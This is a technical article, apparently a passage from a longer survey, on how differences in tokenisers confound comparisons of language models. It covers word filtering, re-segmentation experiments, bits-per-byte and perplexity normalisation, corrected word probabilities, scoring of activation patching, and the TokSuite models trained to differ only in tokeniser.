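The surviving words tend to be common and short, because BPE builds whole-word tokens by merging frequent pairs. If the vocabulary comes mostly from English text, they also tend to be English.

GPT-2 splits 23% of English words and Gemma 2 splits 11%, so keeping only words that neither tokeniser splits would leave between 66% and 77% of them, depending on how much the two sets of split words overlap. Almost no Hindi words would remain, because GPT-2 splits Hindi heavily. Filtering whole sentences is difficult even in English, because if each word independently had a 77% chance of passing the filter, only 7% of ten-word sentences would contain no split words. Researchers therefore usually have to filter only the target words and accept split words in the surrounding text.

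Filtering the words can hide a real difference between models. Suppose a probe is equally accurate in models A and B on common words but less accurate in B on rare words, and splitting a word into several tokens doesn't affect accuracy in either model. If the filter keeps 380 of 600 common words but only 20 of 400 rare ones, the words on which the models differ fall from 40% of the sample to 5%.

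| | Common words | Rare words | Accuracy on all words | Accuracy on filtered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 89% | 94.25% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 81% | 93.25% |
| Gap | 0 points | 20 points | 8 points | 1 point |

The gap falls from eight points to one because the filter removed the rare words, where the models differ. A researcher who overlooks this might wrongly attribute most of the gap to the tokenisers.

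Comparing whole and split words of similar frequency would reveal the mistake, because the gap on rare words is 20 points whether or not the tokenisers split them. The researcher could also weight the filtered results so that rare words again count for 40% of the total, which would restore the eight-point gap. But that estimate would depend heavily on 20 words, so collecting more rare words that pass the filter would be better.

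### Several segmentations of one string

A researcher can also keep the text and the model fixed and change only the segmentation. Any change in the activations or answers is then an estimate of the measurement effect within that model.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* describes a procedure with an adjustable rate:

1. Tokenise the text normally.
2. Select each token independently with a chosen probability, such as 20%.
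3. Replace each selected token with a random sequence of shorter tokens from the same vocabulary that spells the same text.
4. Leave special markers and the chat template unchanged.

To compare two particular models, it is often more useful to copy one model's token boundaries into the other. If GPT-2 keeps "1989" whole, a researcher can give it the four digits separately, as Qwen 3 would receive them. The reverse is impossible because Qwen 3's tokeniser always splits numbers into digits, so it has no token for the whole year. This control can therefore show how shorter tokens affect a model, but often not how longer ones would.

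Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, measure how far the activation at a word's last token moves. At layer $\ell$, the distance is

$$d_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{h_\ell^{\text{alt}}}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{alt}}\rVert}-\frac{h_\ell^{\text{normal}}}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{normal}}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{alt}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{normal}}$ are the activations under the alternative and normal segmentations. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. They average it over 50 random segmentations of each of 1,000 common English words. A single alternative would not be enough, because two splits of one word can give very different results, as Busigin and Pinter found.

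Distances in two models are not directly comparable, because all activations may lie closer together in one of them. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between unrelated words in the same model and layer helps correct for this. Suppose that splitting a word differently moves its activation by 0.3 in both models. If unrelated words are typically 0.6 apart in one model and 1.2 apart in the other, the relative movement is 50% in the first and 25% in the second.

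The movement also depends on the layer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and re-split half the tokens in programming prompts. As training progressed, re-splitting moved the final token's activation less in the earlier layers examined, though still not by zero, and more in the last layer. The increase is hard to interpret because only a normalisation step, which rescales the activation, separates the last layer from the one before it. The distance formula above removes differences in overall length, but normalisation can also change a vector's direction.

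*TokDrift* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after changing the spacing and naming style in code. The similarity between activations before and after the change was almost zero at the input, higher in the middle layers and lower again at the output. This control is looser because the text itself changed. Both results suggest that segmentation has less influence in the middle layers than at the output.

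A researcher can use probes to test the effect of segmentation in two ways. Training a probe on normal segmentations and testing it on alternative ones shows whether the new split changes the activations enough to cause errors. Training and testing a new probe on the alternative segmentations shows whether the information is still there. If only the original probe fails, the model still represents the property, but in a different form.

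### Qwen3 and Gemma 3 across languages

In English, changing the segmentation often has a modest effect on a model's answers. *Broken Tokens?* gave instruction-tuned models random segmentations of 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Performance generally fell further as the tokens became shorter.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended the test to 27 languages and six benchmarks. For each text, they randomly sampled from all possible segmentations and also split the text into single characters.

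| Model | Normal score | Relative drop, random segmentation | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Gemma loses slightly less than Qwen under random segmentation but more under single-character segmentation, so neither is consistently less sensitive to segmentation. Sensitivity also depends on more than the tokeniser. On multilingual maths problems, random segmentation lowered the scores of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%, although they all use the same tokeniser.

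The number of possible segmentations also differs between the models. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main comparison because Qwen3 already splits their text almost into single characters. They reported separate results on a set of science questions for seven of these languages, including the following three.

| Language and model | Possible segmentations per sentence | Normal accuracy | Random segmentation | Single characters |
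|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati, Qwen3 8B | about 13 | 54.3% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| Gujarati, Gemma 3 12B | about 10⁶⁰ | 60.8% | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| Tamil, Qwen3 8B | about 10¹⁰ | 36.1% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| Tamil, Gemma 3 12B | about 10⁷² | 40.8% | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| Telugu, Qwen3 8B | about 10¹⁷ | 42.7% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Telugu, Gemma 3 12B | about 10⁵⁶ | 44.8% | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Splitting Gujarati text into characters lowers Gemma's score by 10.5 points and Qwen's by only 1.5. This is weak evidence that Qwen handles fragmented text better, because the splitting barely changed Qwen's input. Many Armenian sentences have only one possible segmentation in Qwen3, so the test cannot detect any effect on those sentences. A small change in score is informative only if the alternative segmentations differ substantially from the normal one.

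Random sampling also favours heavily fragmented text. If every part of an eight-letter word were in the vocabulary, the word would have 128 possible segmentations. Only seven of these have two tokens, while the average segmentation has 4.5. A researcher should therefore choose segmentations by how many tokens they add and report that number for each model.

Ghosh and Jyothi tried to separate the effect of boundaries from that of length by using segmentations with at most 5% more tokens than normal. They conclude that the drop in accuracy largely persists. But in results that appear to come from Qwen3 8B, accuracy on the science questions fell by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 under unrestricted random segmentation, so more than half of the drop disappeared. The 2.8-point average also includes large differences between languages, with drops of 0.1 points in English and 7.8 in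 Hungarian. These segmentations also changed fewer boundaries than unrestricted ones, so the test does not fully separate the two effects.

They also tested activations directly, using the final-layer activation at a sentence's last token to find its translation. Both kinds of re-segmentation reduced accuracy in all three models, and Qwen was the most robust. The middle layers may not be equally sensitive, because the last layer mainly prepares the prediction of the next token.

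### Why unfamiliar segmentations can overstate the effect

In an ordinary comparison, each model receives text segmented much as it was in training, so the units differ between models but are familiar to each. Giving a model an alternative segmentation changes the units and also makes them unfamiliar, so the measured shift includes both effects.

Steger and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliarity can account for most of the change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about the letters in words. The model fine-tuned on normal segmentations answered 94.0% correctly, but random segmentation lowered this by 29.8 points. One version fine-tuned on moderately varied segmentations scored 94.8% on normal text and lost only 0.5 points under random segmentation. The random segmentations therefore contained enough information to answer the questions, but the first model had not learned to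 use it. The result may not extend to tasks that depend less on spelling.

Models also seem to treat unusual segmentations as misspellings. *Broken Tokens?* found that when text was split into characters, base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, often replied with misspelt nonsense, even when they seemed to have understood the question. Instruction-tuned models usually replied fluently. A large change in a base model's output may therefore come from imitating apparent errors rather than failing to understand the text.

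A new segmentation sometimes improves results. When the same study grouped the digits of large numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes detected rhymes better when slashes separated the letters of each word, although the slashes also changed the text. Gains on some items can cancel losses on others, so a researcher should report the mean absolute change as well as the mean change.

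Suppose a probe scores 88% in model A and 83% in model B. If A's score falls by one point when its input is segmented more like B's, segmentation at test time probably doesn't explain the five-point gap. If it falls by six points, segmentation might explain the gap, but the drop could also occur because A rarely saw such segmentations in training. A small drop is therefore easier to interpret than a large one. Repeating the test with 10%, 20% and 40% of tokens re-split would show whether the result depends on extreme fragmentation.

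### Adjusting for token count

Instead of discarding split words, a researcher can include token count in a regression. Let $y_{im}$ be the result for word $i$ in model $m$, and $k_{im}$ the number of tokens in that word. Let $G_m$ be 1 for GPT-2 XL and 0 for Gemma 2 2B. Then

$$y_{im}=\beta_0+\beta_1G_m+\beta_2(k_{im}-1)+\beta_3G_m(k_{im}-1)+\varepsilon_{im}$$

Subtracting 1 from the token count makes $\beta_1$ the difference between the models on whole words. Each additional token changes the result by $\beta_2$ in Gemma and by $\beta_2+\beta_3$ in GPT-2. The last term, $\varepsilon_{im}$, is the variation the other terms do not explain.

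The interaction $\beta_3$ matters because models can respond differently to splitting. In the earlier detokenisation example, a property of whole words became readable at layer 2 in both models, but for words split into two fragments it became readable at layer 9 in GPT-2 XL and layer 4 in Gemma. The regression gives $\beta_1=0$, $\beta_2=2$ and $\beta_3=5$, so the models differ only on split words. Without the interaction, the regression would put GPT-2 XL about 0.8 layers behind Gemma on whole words, even though the models do not differ there.

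Token count can also act as a proxy for word frequency. In the filtering example, model B was worse on rare words, which usually have more tokens, so a regression that omits frequency could attribute this to splitting. The researcher should therefore include word frequency and its interaction with the model, and account for each word appearing once per model. The adjustment also requires words with similar token counts in both models. If every Hindi word had at least six tokens in GPT-2 and at most four in Gemma, the estimated difference at equal counts would be an extrapolation.

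Fertility is less useful than the token count of each word. With two models and one language, there are only two fertility values, so no regression can separate fertility from the models' other differences. Adding more models with the same tokenisers doesn't help much, because they add no new fertility values.

Ghosh and Jyothi used a related regression to predict whether a model would answer a science question correctly after random segmentation, controlling for whether it had answered correctly under normal segmentation. In English, an increase of 0.1 in the question's normal number of tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 11%. The reduction was about 9% in Chinese and 1% in Italian and Basque. Questions with more tokens per word probably also contain rarer words, so these figures do not isolate the effect of splitting.

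Whether to adjust for token count depends on the claim, because a tokeniser affects the result partly through the number of tokens it produces. If the claim is about which released model handles customers' messages better, adjustment removes part of the difference that matters to the user. If the claim is about the effect of the tokeniser, adjustment removes the part that comes from using more tokens but leaves other parts, such as the effect of where the boundaries fall.

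Adjustment is more appropriate for a claim about architecture or training data, but it can still remove too much. GPT-2's longer delay on split words may come from its position encoding, which is part of its architecture. Reporting only $\beta_1$ would miss that difference, so the results should also include $\beta_3$.

In a typo experiment, the typo partly determines the edited word's token count, so adjusting for that count would remove some of the harm the experiment is meant to measure. Adjusting for the original word's count avoids this problem and still lets the researcher compare words that started with the same number of tokens.

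## Comparing losses and word probabilities across vocabularies

Researchers often score an intervention on a model's internals by how much it changes the loss, as Chan and colleagues did when they patched attention heads. If the loss is an average over tokens, a change of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two models that split text into different tokens.

### Per-token loss and bits per byte

Suppose a tokeniser splits a text of $B$ bytes into $N$ tokens. The model's total loss on the text is

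$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Per-token loss is $L/N$. Bits per byte converts nats to bits and divides by the length of the text instead:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{B\ln 2}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{L/N}{\ln 2}$$

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this conversion to compare models with different tokenisers. The conversion can reverse a ranking, as in this example of two models on the same 100 bytes of text.

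| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 3.0 nats | 75 nats | 1.08 |
| Model B | 20 | 3.5 nats | 70 nats | 1.01 |

Model A has the lower loss per token because its tokens are shorter and each is easier to predict. But model B gives the whole text a probability about 148 times as high ($e^{75-70}$), so it predicts this text better.

### Untrained models do not tie

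Researchers often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokeniser, and Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works that say this or nearly this. They test the claim on models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A metric independent of the tokeniser would give all such models the same score.

Per-token loss is not directly comparable between models with different vocabularies. An untrained model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$ on every token, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary and 12.5 for one of 256,000 tokens. Among untrained models, the one with the smallest vocabulary therefore seems best.

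Bits per byte also fails as a comparison across vocabularies, because even an untrained model's score depends on vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of $V$ entries, that score is $\log_2 V$ bits per token multiplied by the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, but the two changes do not cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained BPE tokenisers with up to about a million entries on English web text. The untrained score was lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with 24,114 entries, and rose to 3.93 with the largest vocabulary. The vocabulary size with the lowest score was 504 entries for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian.

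These differences arise because BPE learns its vocabulary from text. Common strings become single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random produces common strings more often than rare ones. A tokeniser that cut text into two-byte blocks would not favour common strings in this way. With 65,536 possible tokens, an untrained model would have a loss of 16 bits per token, or exactly 8 bits per byte. Blocks of any other length give the same loss per byte.

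### The three-way trade-off

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove this head start without losing something else. They consider a tokeniser and a model together as a pair, and call the probabilities that the pair gives to whole texts its predictions. They would like a metric to have three properties:

- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokeniser fixed, any predictions that differ from the true distribution of texts get a worse expected score.
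- **Same predictions, same score.** If two pairs agree on the probability of every text, the metric rates them equally, even if their tokenisers segment it differently.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokeniser.

The theorem is that no metric has all three properties if two tokenisers lose no information and their untrained models make different predictions. To prove it, suppose the true distribution of texts matches the predictions of the first untrained pair, and a model on the first tokeniser copies the predictions of the second untrained pair. The first property implies that the first untrained pair beats this copy. The second implies that the copy scores the same as the second untrained pair. The first untrained pair therefore beats the second, which violates the third property.

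Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokeniser would make all untrained models tie, but two model-tokeniser pairs with identical predictions could then get different scores. The subtracted score measures how much training has improved a model's score, while bits per byte measures how well the trained model and its tokeniser together predict the text.

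For trained models, the third property is often the easiest to give up. The theorem doesn't show how much of the head start survives training, and someone who wants to know which of two released models predicts a text better doesn't need to remove it. Bits per byte is still a good measure for that comparison, but part of the difference may come from the vocabulary, so it is a poor measure of which network learned more.

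Bits per byte can also be a poor guide to which model answers questions better. On the answer letters of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, untrained models had the same accuracy at every vocabulary size, but their bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. Among trained models that differed mainly in their tokenisers, bits per byte was only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks.

The loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question has two parts. Suppose a model gives the four options a combined probability of 10%, and 70% of that goes to the correct one. The correct option then has a probability of 0.07 and a loss of 2.66 nats. Of this loss, 2.30 nats come from the probability given to text that is not an option, and 0.36 from the choice among the options. If an intervention raises the combined probability to 20% and the correct option's share stays at 70%, the loss falls by 0.69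 nats, although the model is no better at choosing. Researchers should therefore report the two parts separately.

### Tokeniser-normalised perplexity and unigram normalisation

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the per-token loss, so it has the same problem with token counts. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose to correct it by dividing every model's total loss by the number of tokens in one reference tokeniser:

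$$\text{normalised perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{L}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

One study tested models on WikiText-2, using Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference. Qwen's tokeniser produced 3.5% more tokens than Llama 3's, and Gemma's produced 2.1% more.

| Model | Ordinary perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.20 | 10.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10.80 | 11.36 |

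The correction moves Qwen from above Llama to below it, so a difference of a few percent in token count can change a ranking.

On a single text, the reference count is the same for every model, so normalised perplexity ranks models in the same order as bits per byte. It therefore keeps and loses the same properties as bits per byte. With Taylor and McCoy's token counts, an untrained Llama 3 would have a normalised perplexity of about 128,000, an untrained Qwen 3 about 230,000 and an untrained Gemma 3 about 340,000. Bits per byte is the better choice for most papers because it doesn't depend on a reference tokeniser.

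Neither metric corrects for differences in context. The token counts for Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma are all exact multiples of 512, which suggests the software cut the text into blocks of 512 tokens. If so, each block covered about 3% less text in Qwen than in Llama, so Qwen had slightly less context for its predictions. It is better to cut the text at the same places for every model.

Another proposal, by Roh and colleagues, subtracts the per-token loss of a unigram model, which assigns each token a probability based only on how often it occurs. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this unigram-normalised loss still depends on the number of bytes per token, so it can give identical predictions different scores.

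Chaofan Tao and colleagues had defended this metric by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is proportional to bits per byte on a single text. But their models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, excluding the vocabulary, and larger models do better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary also differed between the two metrics at every model size.

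| Metric | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | yes | no | no |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no |
| Normalised perplexity | yes | yes | no |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | yes | no | yes |
| Unigram-normalised loss | yes | no | only if "untrained" means the token-frequency model |

### When word probabilities add up to more than one

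Many experiments need the probability of a single word, for example to test whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural noun. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of the word's tokens. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that this can produce impossible probabilities.

Most tokenisers attach a space to the start of a word, so a word's own tokens don't show that it has ended. For example, GPT-2 splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron". If a model is certain that " mat" comes next and that "ron" follows it, the usual method of multiplying token probabilities gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1. These probabilities add up to 2, even though only one of the two words can come next.

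In less extreme cases, the method still makes "mat" at least as probable as "matron" in every context, even after "I was a". It also puts the penalty for the unlikely word "mat" on the next word. After "I was a mat", the model gives "ron" a high probability and therefore gives " in" a low one.

Oh and Schuler's correction counts the space after a word as part of that word and leaves out the space before it:

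$$P_{\text{corrected}}(w)=P(w)\times\frac{P(\text{space next}\mid\text{text up to and including }w)}{P(\text{space next}\mid\text{text before }w)}$$

Here "space next" means that the next token begins with a space, so its probability is the total probability of all such tokens. Suppose this probability is 0.99 after "I was a", 0.08 after "I was a mat" and 0.95 after "I was a matron". Suppose also that " mat" has a probability of 0.02 after "I was a", and that "ron" then follows with a probability of 0.9.

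| Word | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.020 | 0.020 × 0.08 / 0.99 = 0.0016 |
| matron | 0.020 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.018 × 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.0173 |

After the correction, "matron" is about eleven times as probable as "mat". The correction also changes the probability of the next word. If " in" had a probability of 0.04 after "mat", the correction divides that by 0.08, which gives about 0.5.

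The error depends on the vocabulary, so it can create a false difference between two models. A second model might make the same predictions about text but store " matron" as one token. Its probability for the token " mat" would be only 0.002, because that would no longer include the probability of "matron". The uncorrected probability of "mat" would be ten times as high in the first model as in the second, but the corrected probability would be 0.0016 in both.

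Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction. It requires no extra run of the model, because the model already outputs a probability for every possible next token. The correction is unnecessary for tokenisers that mark the end of a word instead of the beginning.

The correction can affect research findings. When Oh and Schuler used GPT-2 to predict how much readers slow down at sentences that are confusing without a comma, the correction reduced the predicted slowdown on the two words after the critical one. Pimentel and Meister found that it significantly changed the measured values in two earlier analyses but not the conclusions. On the same two collections of reading times, Oh and Schuler found that corrected probabilities gave a poorer fit, while Pimentel and Meister found a small improvement. Oh and Schuler suspect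 that the difference comes from the other variables in the regressions.

Researchers also have to decide whether punctuation ends a word. If only a space ends a word, a noun that usually comes before a comma gets a low corrected probability. Researchers should apply the same rule to every model. The correction hardly matters for whole sentences, because each word's extra factor cancels against the next word's, leaving only the factor for the space at the very end.

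### Converting token models to characters or bytes

A more general solution is to calculate what a token model predicts about characters or bytes. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many token sequences can spell the same string. The string's true probability is the sum over all of them, so counting only the normal segmentation underestimates it. Schaeffer and Koyejo, reviewing earlier work, write that the normal segmentation usually accounts for almost all of the total, but not always for long words or text unlike the training data. Misspelt text may therefore need more care than clean text.

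The differences are much larger when a string ends partway through a token. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, "one" has a probability of 0.0000005, because the space and the word were almost always together in a single token in GPT-2's training data.

Vieira and colleagues avoid this by finding the token sequences that spell the prompt, where the last token may run past the prompt's end. For "Hello, worl", the most probable sequence is "Hello", "," and " world", with 98.2% of the total probability, and others end in longer tokens such as " worldwide". The probability that the next character is "d" is the total probability for "Hello, world" divided by the total for "Hello, worl". The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues also provide an approximation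 that keeps only the most probable ones.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a token-level model has a statistically equivalent byte-level model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by considering only sequences that the tokeniser could produce. On 100-character extracts, its method processed an average of 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenisation.

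| Bits per character | OLMo2 1B, English | Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token predictions | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| Next character, no correction | 6.94 | 5.47 |
| Next character, converted model | 0.87 | 3.43 |

The conversion therefore preserves the quality of the model's predictions, while asking the model for the next character without the conversion gives misleading results. Hayase and colleagues list their method as working with byte-level BPE, which GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3 use. For SentencePiece BPE, which is closer to Gemma's tokeniser, they list the earlier exact method. Their own method doesn't yet support Unigram.

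*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) considers changing the model so that it gives no probability to segmentations the tokeniser would never produce. A researcher could then compute a string's probability from its normal segmentation alone, but would be studying a modified model.

Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities is most useful when the text of interest starts or ends inside a token in one of the models, or when a researcher wants to compare two models' full predictions at the same point. It doesn't make untrained models' losses equal, because it preserves their predictions. It also leaves the activations unchanged, so each one still corresponds to a token. Someone who patches an activation and then reads byte probabilities may have to repeat the patch in several token sequences, possibly at different positions.

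### Scoring an intervention

The first step is to measure the loss only on text that the intervention leaves unchanged, such as the sentence after a typo. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) does this in OLMo-2 7B by splitting one token of the prompt in two and measuring the loss on a fixed target. Across 526 possible splits in twenty sentences, the largest increase in loss was 4.02 nats. Because the target was fixed, the increase must come from the model's response to the split. If the scored text includes the corrupted tokens, the loss also rises because random tokens are hard to predict, and no patch can remove that part of the increase.

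The next table extends the earlier example of 100 bytes. Both models read a corrupted prompt, and the researcher then patches one component.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the span | 25 | 20 |
| Total loss, clean prompt | 75 nats | 70 nats |
| Total loss, corrupted prompt | 100 nats | 90 nats |
| Total loss after patching | 90 nats | 80 nats |
| Increase per token | 1.0 nat | 1.0 nat |
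| Increase over the span | 25 nats | 20 nats |
| Loss removed by the patch | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Share of the increase recovered | 40% | 50% |

The corruption seems to raise the loss per token equally in both models, but to raise the total loss over the span more in model A. The patch lowers the loss by the same amount in both models, which reverses a larger share of the increase in model B.

Total loss over a fixed span is the best starting point, because both totals cover the same text. The span should begin and end where both tokenisers have a boundary, normally before a space. However, the total mixes the effect of the intervention with how well each model already predicted the span, and a few very surprising tokens can dominate it.

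Subtracting the clean loss removes the difference in starting points. It also gives untrained models equal scores, since a model that gives every token the same probability has the same loss whatever the prompt. But a model that ignores the prompt then looks perfectly robust, while the loss of one that uses the prompt well can rise more when the prompt is corrupted. The subtraction must also use total losses over the same text, whereas Chan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 used losses per token.

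Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, show that an average over tokens can mislead even after subtraction. They disturbed either the early or the late layers of three models and measured the fall in accuracy at predicting a token three places ahead. Prediction seemed to depend more on the early layers for maths solutions than for Wikipedia text. When they left out tokens that were only whitespace, this difference reversed in all three models.

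| Extra dependence of maths on early layers | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Without whitespace tokens | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text. That prediction was often correct, because whitespace was 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict, compared with under 3% in Wikipedia.

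The problem that arose when Li and colleagues compared two kinds of text can also arise when two tokenisers split the same text. Qwen and Llama 3 use a separate token for the space before a number, unlike GPT-2, so an average over tokens gives lone spaces more weight in Qwen and Llama 3. Reporting separate results for words, numbers, punctuation and spaces would reveal this.

The study also found a smaller effect on content words in five models, but this largely disappeared after accounting for how many of the words each model had predicted correctly before the intervention. Researchers who compare two models should therefore also report each model's accuracy on the clean text.

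Recovery expresses the effect of a patch as a fraction of each model's own gap:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{corrupted}}-L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{corrupted}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

If all three losses cover the same tokens, the unit cancels, so recovery is the same in nats per token or bits per byte. This makes it the most convenient score for comparing patches across tokenisers. But it does not show the size of the effect, since a patch that removes 10 of 20 nats and one that removes 0.1 of 0.2 both score 50%. It is also unstable when corruption raises the loss only slightly. If the increase is 0.5 nats, an error of 0.2 nats in the patched loss changes recovery by 40 percentage points. Summing the losses over many examples before dividing is safer than averaging the percentages, because examples that the corruption barely affects then have little influence.

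Recovery also doesn't make the patches comparable. Restoring one position may restore a whole word in one model and half a word in the other, so the researcher should patch every token of the word in both. Readers can calculate all of these scores themselves if a paper gives the clean, corrupted and patched totals for each model and the span's length in bytes.

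## Experiments that change only the tokeniser

Even if a researcher matches the stimuli, the activations and the units of loss, the two models have learned from different tokens. The most direct way to measure the effect is to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. Most researchers can't afford to retrain Llama 3 or Gemma with another tokeniser, but several groups have trained smaller models for this purpose.

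### TokSuite's fourteen models

Altıntaş and colleagues, who presented TokSuite at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), trained fourteen models with the design of Llama 3.2 1B. Each model uses a different existing tokeniser, such as that of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 or Gemma 2. All fourteen were trained on the same mixture of sources, with 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

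Random starting weights can also make models differ, so the researchers gave every model the same ones. This is simple for the layers, which have the same shape in every model, but the embedding tables have different numbers of rows. They solved the problem in four steps:

1. Convert every vocabulary entry to the bytes it stands for, allowing for markers that only some tokenisers use, such as the "##" that mBERT puts before a fragment in the middle of a word.
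2. Combine the fourteen vocabularies into one list without duplicates, called the super vocabulary.
3. Create one random starting vector for each entry in the list.
4. Give each model the vectors for the tokens in its own vocabulary.

A token such as " the" starts with the same vector in every model whose vocabulary includes it. The models still differ in size because of their embedding tables. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

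Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models on easy questions that they had altered, for example with typos, missing accents or decorative Unicode letters. A score of 0.25 means that a model lost a quarter of the accuracy it had on the unaltered questions. Average scores ran from 0.17 for TokenMonster, an unusual English-only tokeniser, to 0.27 for Mistral's Tekken. The four families' tokenisers scored almost the same. The researchers also trained two more models with Llama's tokeniser but different starting weights, to see how much those weights affect the scores.

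| Change to the question | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 2 | Spread across the four | Spread across three Llama runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accents, other languages | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Typos and other noise, English | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Typos and other noise, other languages | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| LaTeX formatting | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
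| Scientific notation and diagrams | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Decorative Unicode letters | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average of all eleven categories | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In most rows, switching between the four tokenisers changed the score about as much as switching the starting weights, or less. Decorative letters are the clearest exception, mainly because of GPT-2. Altıntaş and colleagues report that most differences among the fourteen models are statistically significant, but their tests don't include the variation between training runs.

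Tokenisers can still have large effects. XGLM's tokeniser converts decorative letters to ordinary ones before the model receives them, and the model lost only 0.11 in that category, compared with an average of 0.53. Lopardo and colleagues found that the fourteen models' average scores on standard benchmarks differed by 4.5 percentage points, and that their scores on a test of analogies differed by as much as 46 points. Two models with similar robustness scores may also work differently internally.

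### Equal tokens or equal text

Every TokSuite model was trained on about 105 billion tokens, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text. The model with GPT-2's tokeniser was trained on 264 gigabytes, the one with Qwen's on 411, the one with Llama's on 452 and the one with Gemma's on 471. If a probe works better in the Gemma version than in the GPT-2 version, the reason could be that the Gemma version had about 78% more training text.

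Altıntaş and colleagues thought giving every model the same text would be worse, because some models would then train for many more steps, and the length of training strongly affects performance. As a check, they also trained four models on identical text.

| Tokeniser | Tokens in the same text (billions) | Average loss of accuracy, equal tokens | Average loss of accuracy, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
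| Llama 3.2 | 104.9 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 100.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 114.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Comma | 169.8 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

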